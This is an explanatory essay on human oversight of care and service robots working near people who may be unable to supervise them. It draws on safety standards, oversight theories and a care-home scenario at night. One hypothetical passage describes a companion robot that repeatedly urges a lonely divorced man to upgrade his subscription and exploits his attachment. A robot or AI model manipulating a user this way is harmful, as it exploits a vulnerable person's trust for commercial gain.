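# Human oversight of robots that work close to people, including people who cannot supervise them

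## Robots near people and the roles people play around them

A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, at home or at work. This is close to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition quoted by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). Many service robots work within reach of the people they serve, in homes, hospitals and care homes, and some of these people cannot watch the robot, judge what it is doing or stop it. Human oversight covers all the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct and stop a system. Supervision is the part of oversight that happens while the robot works, when someone watches it or answers its alerts and can intervene.

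In a hypothetical care home, a woman with dementia wakes at three in the morning and sits up. A sensor under her mattress detects the movement, and a wheeled robot with two padded arms comes in from the corridor, greets her by name, slides one arm behind her back and begins to bring her to her feet. The only carer on duty is upstairs, changing another resident's bedding. Getting the woman up could be a mistake because her left foot has caught in the blanket, she has a sore hip that nobody entered into the system, or she only wanted to sit for a moment.

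The woman feels the pull first, but she may not connect it with the robot, or she may object in words that its speech software does not classify as a refusal. Her roommate is asleep. The carer's phone buzzes when the robot raises an alert, but the robot does so only if its own sensors detect a problem, and they might not detect the one with the blanket. The red stop button is on the robot's back, where the woman can't reach it, and she doesn't know it is there. The carer could get to it in perhaps two minutes. Before then, only the robot's own safety system could stop it, or possibly an operator in another building, if the home pays for one.

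The scene is invented, but most of its parts exist. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027) describes a system designed to prevent unsafe exits from bed. Bed and thermal sensors detect that a patient intends to get up, a mobile robot engages the patient, and a robotic arm hands over objects. Lifting the patient would go a step beyond what this system does.

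### Kinds of robot and what each does to a body

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the safety standard for personal care robots, deals with mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers. It covers robots that touch people and applies to users "irrespective of age or capability", including the woman in the scene.

A mobile servant is a robot that travels around a building to fetch and carry things or give people reminders. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes one called the Stretch 4, which some people have compared to a coat rack on wheels. Its telescoping gripper can pick up a water bottle and hold it out while a person drinks through a straw. Such a robot mostly doesn't touch people. The danger is that it will drive into someone or stop in the path of a person using a walking frame.

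A physical assistant does part of the work of a person's muscles. It lifts a person, steadies them as they walk, or straps to their legs as an exoskeleton. Some give light help, such as the robotic cane in the review by Ragusa and colleagues, which vibrates, lights the way and helps with balance. Bedside robots give heavier help. They have to touch the person to do their job, and the force they use can also bruise skin or wrench a shoulder. A person carrier, such as a self-driving wheelchair, moves with its passenger aboard, so the passenger can't simply step away from an error.

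Social robots interact with people through speech, gestures and screens. ElliQ, a tabletop companion for older adults, starts conversations and gives reminders without being asked, which Ragusa and colleagues note some users may find intrusive. A badly timed prompt can lead an unsteady person to stand up or take a dose of medicine twice, even if the robot never touches them.

Collaborative arms are industrial robots that share a workspace with people, usually without a fence. They fall under a different standard, ISO 10218, but are relevant to care because much of the engineering for safe contact between robots and people began with them.

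Humanoids combine several of these functions. They can fetch, talk and in principle lift, and many are as tall as an adult. A two-legged robot has to run its motors constantly to stay balanced, so cutting the power may make it fall. O'Brien reports that humanoids are still far from useful in most homes, and that a humanoid that trips and falls endangers people with limited mobility. A robot with a wheeled base avoids most of that problem but can't climb stairs.

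Similar machines can fall into different categories. The 2014 standard excludes medical devices, so two similar lifting machines can come under different rules if only one is sold for medical use. ISO's *Robotics*, the draft that will replace it, also covers service robots in private and commercial use but again excludes medical and industrial applications. In mid-2026 the draft was still going through approval.

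### From sensor to movement

To control its movements, a robot first has to measure its surroundings and its own state. Cameras and depth scanners locate objects and people, encoders in the joints measure the robot's posture, and force sensors measure how hard it is pushing. Some of the sensors may be part of the building. The Stretch 4, for example, combines its own readings with those from other sensors around the home to work out where it is and who is in the room.

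A controller then turns the readings into the next movement or prompt. In a programmed controller, engineers have written the rules. According to O'Brien, Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old man in New Hampshire with a brain injury and dementia, lives with a Stretch 4 that prompts him to wash only after he has gone into the bathroom, and the whole care protocol hangs on the wall of the flat. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training data instead. The current form is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movement commands. In a press release carried as APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), the Japanese company donut robotics, which is selling this technology, concedes that it "is still at an early stage of development worldwide". The difference between the two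 kinds of controller matters greatly for oversight, because Brian's wife can read the rule about the bathroom, but nobody can inspect a trained network and tell what it will do when a blanket has caught a foot. Testers have to try that situation, which they can do only if they have thought of it.

A separate safety system, usually much simpler than the controller, can override it. This system carries out safety functions, meaning functions that reduce a risk and whose failure would increase it, such as limiting speed when a person is near. When it detects a hazard, it triggers a protective stop by itself. The two systems are kept separate so that a fault in the controller does not also disable the check on it. This separation is more visible in some designs than in others. 1X makes a home humanoid called NEO, and its *NEO Factory* (2026) describes one on-board computer that runs AI for "safety-critical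 functions" along with perception and decision-making. NEO may well have independent safety circuits, but a buyer could not tell from that description.

A safety system also checks only what its sensors measure. At the bedside, it can detect that the arm is pushing too hard, but not whether the woman wanted to stand up.

The last element is a remote operator, a person who monitors or drives the robot from another place. Many robots don't have one, but according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), most current applications of humanoids are specialised and often require teleoperation.

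How much may the robot do before a human agrees? Ragusa and colleagues graded 93 remote-care systems on exactly this:

| Level | Authority of the system | The same task at the bedside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A0 | Senses, predicts or relays data, without decision support | The mattress sensor logs that she sat up |
| A1 | Analyses, alerts or recommends; humans decide on care | The carer's phone buzzes |
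| A2 | Prepares or triggers an action under human authorisation or supervision | The robot comes to the bed and waits for the carer's approval |
| A3 | Acts without immediate confirmation, within set rules | The robot starts to lift |

Most systems, 67 of the 93, were at A1. Nine of the 16 with a robot body reached A2 or A3, compared with 13 of the 77 without one. These numbers are small, and the review included only robots linked to a wider monitoring or care system, so the proportions are weak evidence about robots in general. The gap matters because monitoring software that misreads a patient raises a false alarm or misses a decline, while a robot at A3 acts on the same error by going to the patient and pushing them.

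### Remove, guard, warn

Safety engineers rank protective measures according to ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for automation research, illustrates the ranking with a robot arm. The best measure is to design the hazard out, for instance by fitting drives too weak to crush anyone. If that is not enough, the engineer adds safeguards, such as a limit on the arm's force in the control system. The maker uses information, such as a sign telling people to keep their distance, only for the risk that still remains. An older edition of the standard, ISO (2003), puts design first because features of the machine itself are likely to stay effective, whereas even good safeguards can fail or people can defeat them, and people may not follow instructions.

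This ranking is hard to apply to the bedside robot. Warnings are nearly useless because nobody can count on the woman to read, understand and remember them. IDEC, a maker of safety components, describes safeguarding as mainly isolating people from the hazard or stopping it, but no fence can separate a person from a robot whose job is to hold her. The robot can still be stopped, but a stop halfway through a lift leaves her hanging in its arms. Safety therefore depends more on design than it would in a factory, yet a physical assistant with an arm too weak to hurt her is probably too weak to lift her. The designer may do better to change the task. A lower bed, a night light and a robot that offers a steady rail for her to pull on would remove much of the hazard, and she would control the force herself.

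Human supervision ranks low in this scheme. IDEC classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure, added on top of the safeguards. ISO 12100, in passages reproduced by the Finnish research centre VTT, requires that a single human action trigger it. The same passages list supervision, along with safe working procedures, as a measure for the organisation that runs the machine, not the designer. A manufacturer who relies on a carer to watch for a known hazard has therefore skipped the higher-ranking steps. Supervision is meant for the risk that remains after design and safeguards, and it can reduce that risk only if the supervisor can see the problem, understand it and act in time.

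Research on humanoids also leans towards engineering. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concern physical safety, with recent work on collision avoidance, compliant parts and control that copes with faults and falls. Standards, cybersecurity and social questions got less attention.

### Who is who around the robot

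| Role | Who that is | At the bedside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | The person the robot serves, able to operate it or not | The woman |
| Carer | Whoever looks after the user, paid or unpaid | The staff member upstairs |
| Supervisor | The person whose task is supervision | The same staff member, on paper |
| Proxy supervisor | Someone who supervises on behalf of a user who cannot | The same staff member again |
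| Bystander | A person nearby who neither uses nor operates the robot | The roommate |
| Remote operator | A person who monitors or drives the robot from elsewhere | Perhaps nobody |
| Deployer | Whoever uses the system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes | The company that runs the home |
| Provider | Whoever develops the system and markets it or puts it into service | The robot's maker |

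The EU AI Act defines the terms "provider" and "deployer" and attaches legal duties to them. The other roles describe what people do, and they can change from one minute to the next. While the carer is upstairs, she is still listed as the supervisor on the duty roster, but she isn't supervising the robot. When she comes down and takes the woman's other arm, she is within the robot's reach herself.

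The roles in the Marquis household overlap more than the table shows. Brenda Marquis, also 59, moves around the flat in a motorised wheelchair and looks after her husband, Brian. She found the robot by writing to a robotics professor at the University of New Hampshire, whose laboratory now runs it in the couple's home as a pilot. Brian is the user. Brenda is carer and supervisor, and partly a user too, since the robot saves her hours of work a day. The laboratory comes closest to being the provider of the care system, but a separate company, Hello Robot, builds the machine. Brenda used to order groceries online because she feared leaving Brian alone for long. Now she goes out to shop or play mahjong. "Robbie's gonna take care of him," she told O'Brien, using the couple's name for the robot.

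While Brenda is out, nobody in the flat is supervising Robbie, unless Brian counts. That seems tolerable for a robot that mostly talks and shows exercise videos, and Brenda benefits from being able to leave the house. The same arrangement would be harder to accept with a robot that lifts, yet a household could easily drift into it because everyone's formal role would stay the same. A family that buys a robot for personal use also has no deployer in the EU sense, so nobody in a private flat has the responsibility for staffing and training at night that the company has in the care home.

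### How many there are, and where

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) sold worldwide in 2025. This was its first count of them, according to idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026), a German science news item. Other estimates for the same year are higher. TechNode (2026) reports an estimate of about 13,000 shipments from the research firm Omdia, and Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports an estimate of 16,000 installations from Counterpoint Research.

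Much of the difference between the estimates probably comes from definitions. IFR leaves out small models and those for research or entertainment. It also works from a sample of 238 suppliers without projecting to the whole industry, so its figure may be too low even for the robots it counts. But IDC (2026), another market researcher, put more than 85% of humanoid deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, so few can be in care, whichever estimate of the total is used. Shipments are rising fast. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and projected over 50,000 for the year.

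Humanoids are still a small share of the robots that people meet. The suppliers in IFR's figures sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. They also sold 34.2 million consumer robots, mainly household machines.

Robots now working in care mostly talk, carry things and patrol. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes the Shenzhen Nursing Home, which began introducing robots in 2019. Robots there play chess with residents and lead tai chi, and a wheeled humanoid delivers supplies and folds clothes in the bedrooms. *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten* (Müller) reports that a German project with the Charité hospital plans to adapt an existing robot to support nurses and entertain patients. None of the 16 robotic systems that Ragusa and colleagues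 reviewed had reached sustained use. ElliQ is in sustained use, but as a consumer product with no clinical role.

The use of robots in private homes is at an earlier stage, and most of the evidence comes from the robots' developers. The University of New Hampshire (UNH, 2026) reported good feedback from in-home tests of its dementia care robot, which generates its prompts "autonomously" from cameras, motion detectors and door sensors. 1X took 10,000 orders for its NEO robot in five days and promised the first deliveries for 2026, but in April it was still giving priority to its own staff, for development and testing in homes. A company in Wuhan announced a free trial of 100 humanoids in ordinary households, starting in the third quarter of 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026).

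The Japanese company donut robotics has the plan closest to the night scene. Since July 2026 it has been testing its humanoid, cinnamon, in a nursing home run by Charm Care, which operates more than 100 such homes and is now investing ¥300 million in the company. The two-legged cinnamon 1 is about 170 cm tall. APOC Wire reports that its patrol functions are complete and that the next step is answering nurse calls. A resident would press the button and make a request, and the robot would come to help. This design assumes that the resident can press the button and explain what she wants.

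## What makes human oversight effective

Naming a night supervisor on the care home's duty roster doesn't by itself make it safer for a robot to lift a resident. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given someone the role and trained them for it. A night porter who happens to look in and stop the robot may prevent an injury to the woman's hip, but he isn't part of the home's oversight. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

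Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into several layers, of which supervision is the real-time one. In the systemic layer, an engineer might read a month of logs, find that the robot keeps misreading blankets, and retrain it. In the compliance layer, an officer might use residents' complaints to demand the same retraining. Neither layer would help the woman tonight, but without them the supervisor would have to catch the same error every night.

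### Approval, veto and limits

People can exercise oversight before, during or after an action. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the options to a 2020 European Commission white paper, which listed four. A human can validate an output before it takes effect, review it afterwards and revise it if necessary, or monitor the running system and disable it if necessary. The fourth option is for designers to build in limits beyond which the system hands over to a human. Someone who takes part in the decisions is usually called "in the loop", someone who watches and steps in when necessary is "on the loop", and someone who determines what the system does at a high level is "in command".

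All four suit software that sorts loan applications, but a moving robot allows less oversight. Its controller sends new commands to the motors many times a second, too many for anyone to approve one by one. A carer can instead approve a stage, such as coming to the bed or starting the lift. This approval is real as long as the robot can wait safely for it, but it reflects only what the carer knows at that moment. It would not account for the blanket catching the woman's foot two seconds later.

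A supervisor who watches and can veto the robot's movement fills that gap if the movement is slow enough. How much the veto achieves depends on what else the supervisor can do. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) call it "trivial monitoring" when a human can only let the machine proceed or halt it, as when a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject. A planner that offers several routes leaves the driver a real choice at the end, and one that consults the driver throughout involves the driver more. A carer with a red stop button is like the driver offered one route. She can halt the lift, but she can't tell the robot to lower the woman gently or to move its arm. Chiodo and colleagues still regard this as a crucial safety role, but they expect such a passive supervisor to be especially prone to fatigue, to automation bias (relying too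 much on what the system does) and to lacking the courage to stop it.

Review afterwards is the weakest mode of oversight for a robot because it can't undo a broken hip the way it can a wrongly refused loan, so it protects only later residents. Limits set beforehand are the only mode that works while everyone is asleep. A cap on the arm's force, or a rule that the robot may not touch anyone between midnight and six, applies whether or not a carer is near. But limits cover only the hazards that someone foresaw. Griesel and Matschak report that the EU's expert group on AI thought intensive testing might compensate for weak supervision, but testing can also miss hazards that nobody foresaw.

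A robot that works near people therefore needs a mixture of oversight modes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering these modes according to the stakes, with a human in the loop for vulnerable groups. In the care home, this could mean fixed limits at all times, a carer's approval before the robot touches anyone, a carer at the bedside during the lift, and a check of the logs in the morning. This is hard to staff, because the residents who most need a human in the loop have only one carer in the building at night.

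### What the supervisor needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a supervisor is effective at mitigating risk exactly when they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

A supervisor has causal power when their actions can make a sufficient difference to the risk. Someone who can only watch has none, and neither does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.

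Self-control means the supervisor can decide on any of the available actions and follow through. A severely sleep-deprived person may lack it, and so may a rested person whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Fitting intentions mean the supervisor wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the interests of everyone involved.

The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues describe an effective supervisor as a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is "sufficient" depends on the context. They leave this vague on purpose, because a factory robot may need a stop button, while the supervisor of software that ranks university applicants only needs to be able to disregard its advice.

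They also list circumstances that help or hinder oversight. One is role conflict, as when a recruiter has to invite the best candidates and also watch the hiring software for unfairness. Care work can create a similar conflict, since a carer who must get twelve residents up before breakfast has a reason to let a doubtful lift continue. Requiring supervisors to explain themselves can also backfire, because someone who has to file a report after every intervention may intervene less. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, applies the conditions to the design of interfaces and jobs. It acknowledges that designers can't keep out people with bad intentions, but argues that motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

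### Meaningful human control

Another account came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments demanded "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, since a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on may control nothing that matters. They also argue that the person in control need not be close by in space or time. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

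Under the tracking condition, the system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it requires that the system would have behaved differently, in the matching way, if the reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but in fact detected snow in the background, so it was right only as long as the wolves appeared with snow. A robot that treats every sitting-up as a wish to stand has the same flaw, and it will seem helpful until a resident only wants to sit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also expect a robot in healthcare to respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop.

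The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helps design or use the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. If the engineers know the robot's limits but think safety is the carer's job, while the carer accepts responsibility but overestimates the robot, nobody satisfies the condition. *Meaningful human control* (2021) treats tracking and tracing as high-level design requirements and notes that they don't yet specify which properties engineers should build.

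The reasons a system tracks may be those of a designer or legislator rather than those of the person beside it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, from distal reasons, which are more general and further removed from the action. A system can follow the proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to follow the distal ones. If the woman presses a button to get up and the robot lifts her, it has tracked her immediate intention, but perhaps not her wish to keep standing up by herself for as long as she can.

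### Where the two accounts disagree

Sterz and colleagues assess the person doing the overseeing, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess the whole arrangement of people, machines and institutions, so the two assessments can differ.

A small robot that brings water at night might be too light and slow to injure anyone and might back away at any cry. Its designers understand its limits and accept responsibility for them, and nobody watches it. This robot may well be under meaningful human control, but it has no effective supervisor because nobody has epistemic access to the room while it works. Sterz and colleagues could reply that their conditions also apply to people elsewhere in the development chain, so the designers provided effective oversight in advance. That seems right only for the risks the designers foresaw.

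The accounts split the same way, but for a different reason, if a manager sets a robot to keep residents in bed so that the home can save on night staff. The robot does this reliably, and the manager knows exactly what it does and who will have to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack. Sterz and colleagues would not count the manager's oversight as effective, because the manager lacks fitting intentions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports a later argument that a system must track the reasons that really count rather than whatever moves the person in charge, which would bring the accounts closer. This disagreement is the more serious one for residents who can't object, because human control of the robot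 protects them only if the person in control is on their side.

### Enough time and a safe state

The supervisor of a robot must also have enough time to act, and the action must lead to a safe state, in which the robot can remain without endangering anyone.

A supervisor's time to intervene runs from the first sign they could notice to the last moment at which acting still helps. In that time the supervisor has to notice the sign, decide what to do and reach the control, and then the robot has to stop. Sterz and colleagues argue that a reflex can count as self-control, using the example of a supervisor who realises that a factory robot is milliseconds away from severely injuring a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. Their argument is reasonable, but with only milliseconds left, the robot would hit the worker anyway.

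Chiodo and colleagues model an emergency stop as a symbol that makes the machine halt immediately "with no output". This describes software well. If someone halts a credit-scoring program, it produces no score and the applicant waits. A robot that is holding a woman half out of bed has no equivalent safe state, because stopping can leave her hanging or, if the robot has two legs, make it fall on her.

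The four conditions probably already cover the extra one if "sufficient causal power" is read strictly. Sterz and colleagues say that time pressure can undermine epistemic access and even causal power, and they cite the EU AI Act's wording on halting in a safe state. Gaube and colleagues include delayed information and the risk of a wrong intervention among the factors that determine whether oversight works. In practice, though, people check for causal power by looking for a button. A separate condition makes them also ask how long the supervisor takes to reach it and what happens to the woman next. It also helps them identify injuries that supervision can't prevent. If an arm can close too hard in a fraction of a second, a safety function has to prevent the injury because no supervisor can.

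### Three supervisors

Applying the conditions for effective oversight gives quite different results for a nurse beside a lifting robot, a parent whose four-year-old is playing with a wheeled robot in the next room, and a remote operator whose video feed has frozen.

| Condition | Nurse | Parent | Remote operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | Yes, if she can reach the stop while holding the patient | Weak: a shout or a phone app | Doubtful: the stop command may need the same broken link |
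| Epistemic access | Good about the patient, poor about the robot's next move | Only what is audible through the wall | None, and the operator doesn't know it |
| Self-control | Good for a short task | Divided between the robot and the cooking | Good |
| Fitting intentions | Good, though other patients are waiting | Very good | Good |
| Enough time | For slow hazards | Rarely | No |
| Safe state | Only if the robot can hold or lower the patient | Likely, if the robot is small and stable | Only if the robot reaches one by itself |

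The nurse is best placed to oversee the robot, but much of her effectiveness depends on the robot itself. If it lifts slowly and lowers the patient when she presses stop, she can deal with a trapped foot. If it freezes instead, she has to take an adult's weight herself.

The parent has the best intentions of the three but can hardly supervise the robot from the next room, because a scream comes through the wall only after the robot has hit the child. The parent can do well at setting limits, for instance by allowing only a light, slow robot and keeping it off the landing. With those limits the arrangement may be acceptable, but the parent's presence next door adds little protection.

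The frozen feed is the hardest failure to see. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain Nozick's theory with a television viewer who leaves a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal to get coffee. Rain interrupts play, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final between the same two players. The viewer comes back, sees Federer about to win and switches off. Federer does win later that day, so the viewer's belief is true, but the viewer didn't know it. Similarly, the remote operator's last frame shows the woman sitting calmly on her bed, and she may still be there, but the operator would believe it just as firmly if she were on the floor. Oversight has therefore failed before anyone comes to harm, and a home that only counts injuries won't notice. A running clock on the picture and a robot that goes to a safe state by itself when the link drops are inexpensive and partly remedy the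 problem.

### Does oversight excuse bad machines?

A regulator might accept a robot that often misreads blankets because a carer will supervise it, and the carer's supervision then becomes a reason not to fix the robot. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, made this kind of criticism of government software. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies ask for, and that the policies then legitimise flawed systems without correcting them, which lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him repeating the first point, about overseers who have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

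Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposed. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since human operators did catch a system's errors in some studies. They also warn against dismissing oversight before it is clear what effective oversight is. Gaube and colleagues concede that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control. Their systemic layer partly addresses this by giving someone the job of correcting the machine. Machine safety engineers already rank design above supervision, and the AI Act directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after its other requirements, so in principle a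 supervisor can't substitute for a better robot.

None of this refutes Green. He distrusts rules on paper, and the four conditions mainly set out the evidence an agency would have to produce. But his argument needs adjusting for robots. A stop control is worth having even if it seldom helps, because it costs little and an appeal cannot undo an injury from a fall. Regulators should not, however, accept a more dangerous robot just because someone is watching it and can stop it.

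### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight works. One is a checklist, which might cover whether the supervisor knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor can go through it quickly, but the list could grow indefinitely, with items on skills, shift lengths and so on, and meeting every item doesn't show that the oversight reduces any risk. For example, the bedside robot would pass the stop button item even though the button is on its back, where the woman can't reach it.

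In 2026, Gaube and colleagues published a template that resembles a checklist but is more thoughtful. It is used to document who monitors what, who decides and who can intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that it would be unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible. That finding is useful, but the exercise shows whether a plan is coherent and didn't measure whether anyone was safer.

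In an experiment, supervisors monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether the supervisors detect errors, intervene when necessary and override the outputs they should. Langer and colleagues point out that such experiments take expertise and money, that results may not carry over to another setting, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

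Findings about oversight also depend on what researchers measure. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone oversight experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to a crash. These feelings matter for responsibility, but they are not a reliable measure of what a person knows, because an operator whose screen has frozen can still feel well informed. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) addresses this problem in partially automated driving by combining measures of behaviour with questionnaires and qualitative accounts.

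Reviewing records is an easier way to check approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. For example, a carer who approves every lift by a robot within a second probably isn't looking at the bed.

Robots are in one respect easier to test than other AI systems, because everyone can agree on whether a robot has dropped a test dummy. Langer and colleagues note that fairness, by contrast, has no agreed ground truth. A care home could stage an unannounced failed lift with a weighted dummy at three in the morning and measure the time from the first sign of trouble to a safe state. The drill would still miss a good deal, because a dummy doesn't struggle or grab the carer's arm, staff may stay unusually alert for weeks afterwards, and no home can stage every rare failure. Langer and colleagues suggest turning to an experiment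 when a checklist gives unclear results. For a robot that lifts people this seems too lenient, because a checklist can give a clear result and still leave out the two minutes the carer needs to come downstairs.

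## When the user cannot supervise the robot

The person a robot is touching is in some ways its best supervisor, because she is always present and feels a bad movement before anyone else sees it. Many users can supervise a robot this way. People tend to call those who can't "vulnerable", which confuses being unable to supervise with being easily harmed or easily influenced, though each can occur without the other two.

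### An engineer, a lonely man and an athlete

An 88-year-old retired engineer with brittle bones uses a lifting robot. A slight bump could break her wrist, but she has read the manual, notices when the arm drifts and wears the stop control on a cord around her neck. Although she is easily harmed, she may well supervise the robot better than her carers would.

A healthy man of fifty has barely talked to anyone since his divorce. Most evenings, his companion robot suggests that he upgrade his subscription. He understands the robot and could switch it off, but he likes it and tends to do what it suggests. A robot's physical presence may strengthen this kind of influence. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in healthcare settings followed instructions from robots more readily than from tablets, although other studies found no significant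 difference in trust between a robot and an on-screen version of it.

A 25-year-old athlete is asleep while a mobile servant robot picks up clothes from her bedroom floor. She can't supervise it until she wakes, even though she is neither frail nor suggestible.

These people need different protections. The engineer needs a low limit on the robot's force, the lonely man needs limits on what the robot may try to sell him, and the athlete needs a robot that keeps away from the bed. Appointing someone to supervise the robot for the engineer would insult her and would not make her wrist any safer.

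### Layers of vulnerability

In *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI*, a survey of household AI, Chandra and Navneet (2025) treat elderly people, children and neurodivergent people as vulnerable groups. They sensibly recommend strong override controls, but their groups include some people who can supervise a robot and leave out others who can't.

According to *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration*, the bioethicist Florencia Luna objects to such lists because a label hides the differences within a group. She proposes thinking of vulnerability as layers that depend on a person's circumstances. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* describes a layer as a disposition that raises the risk of harm in a particular context, and says that a trigger turns that risk into actual harm. A layer can come from the person, such as an illness, or from outside, such as a policy.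 Other people can often remove one layer while the rest remain.

For the woman in the care home, the layers of vulnerability are her sore hip, her dementia, the single night carer and the stop button she can't reach. If she wakes at three in the morning, all of these affect her at once. Nobody can cure her dementia, but the home could hire a second night carer and the robot's maker could move the button. Someone who just writes "vulnerable resident" in her file will probably not think of either change.

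The label can also demean people. *Shared decision making in mental health* argues that a rigid label stigmatises people, invites overprotection and makes them look incapable of deciding. It can also keep them out of research, which leaves them less protected because nobody finds out what works for them. In robotics, *Relational autonomy with robots* (Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà, 2026) reports a study of a feeding robot with nine patients in a Barcelona hospital, which excluded anyone with dementia or delirium. Caution is reasonable when a robot puts a spoon in someone's mouth, but the exclusion means that staff on dementia wards can learn little from the results.

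Thinking in layers takes more work than listing groups. *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19* reports that attempts to map vulnerabilities with local informants in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam often produced a list of groups anyway. A robot maker can't interview every future buyer, and legislators also write in categories. Groups are probably good enough for deciding whom to include in tests, but they are a poor guide to what a particular resident needs at night.

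### Why someone can't supervise

| Inability | Examples | What may help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting | Advanced dementia, infancy | A proxy supervisor who knows the person and respects signs of refusal |
| Fluctuating | Delirium, fatigue, the effects of medication | Asking again each time, and settling what can be settled in good hours |
| Situational | Asleep, fallen, held by the robot, unable to reach or speak to it | Waiting, or a control that works from where the person is |

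When a person's ability to supervise a robot fluctuates, it is easy to misjudge, because someone who agreed to the robot in the afternoon may not understand it at night. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, interviewed 14 carers and practitioners, who said that disorientation comes and goes, sometimes within short intervals. Eight said it was a particular problem at night, when few staff are on duty and the family is absent. The user is therefore least able to supervise the robot when the fewest people are available to do it for her. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) treats capacity as specific to a decision and a time, and warns against inferring it from a diagnosis.

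Anyone can be in a situation where they can't supervise a robot, and the robot itself can cause it. A lifting robot may pin the arm its user needs to press the stop button, and a user who can't speak can't control a robot that takes only spoken commands. These are often the cheapest cases to fix, for instance by adding a second stop button to the bed rail.

Someone who can't supervise a robot may still be able to refuse what it does. A person with advanced dementia may not know enough to supervise and may still pull her arm away. That is a clear enough refusal, but the robot or someone nearby has to respond to it.

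### Support before substitution

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which has 194 parties, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties and to exercise them. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities distinguishes it from mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, which vary between people and with circumstances. The committee reads Article 12 as forbidding states to take away someone's legal capacity because of a diagnosis, a choice others think is bad, or a failed test of understanding.

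The state must instead give her access to support in making decisions. Support could be a trusted person, information in an understandable form, recognition of gestures that only a few people can interpret, or a plan in which she sets out her wishes for a time when she may be unable to communicate them. If nobody can establish what an adult wants, even after significant efforts, the committee asks for the "best interpretation of will and preferences" in place of a judgment about her best interests. The question would then be whether this woman would want a robot to lift her, given what people know of her, rather than whether being lifted by one is good for residents.

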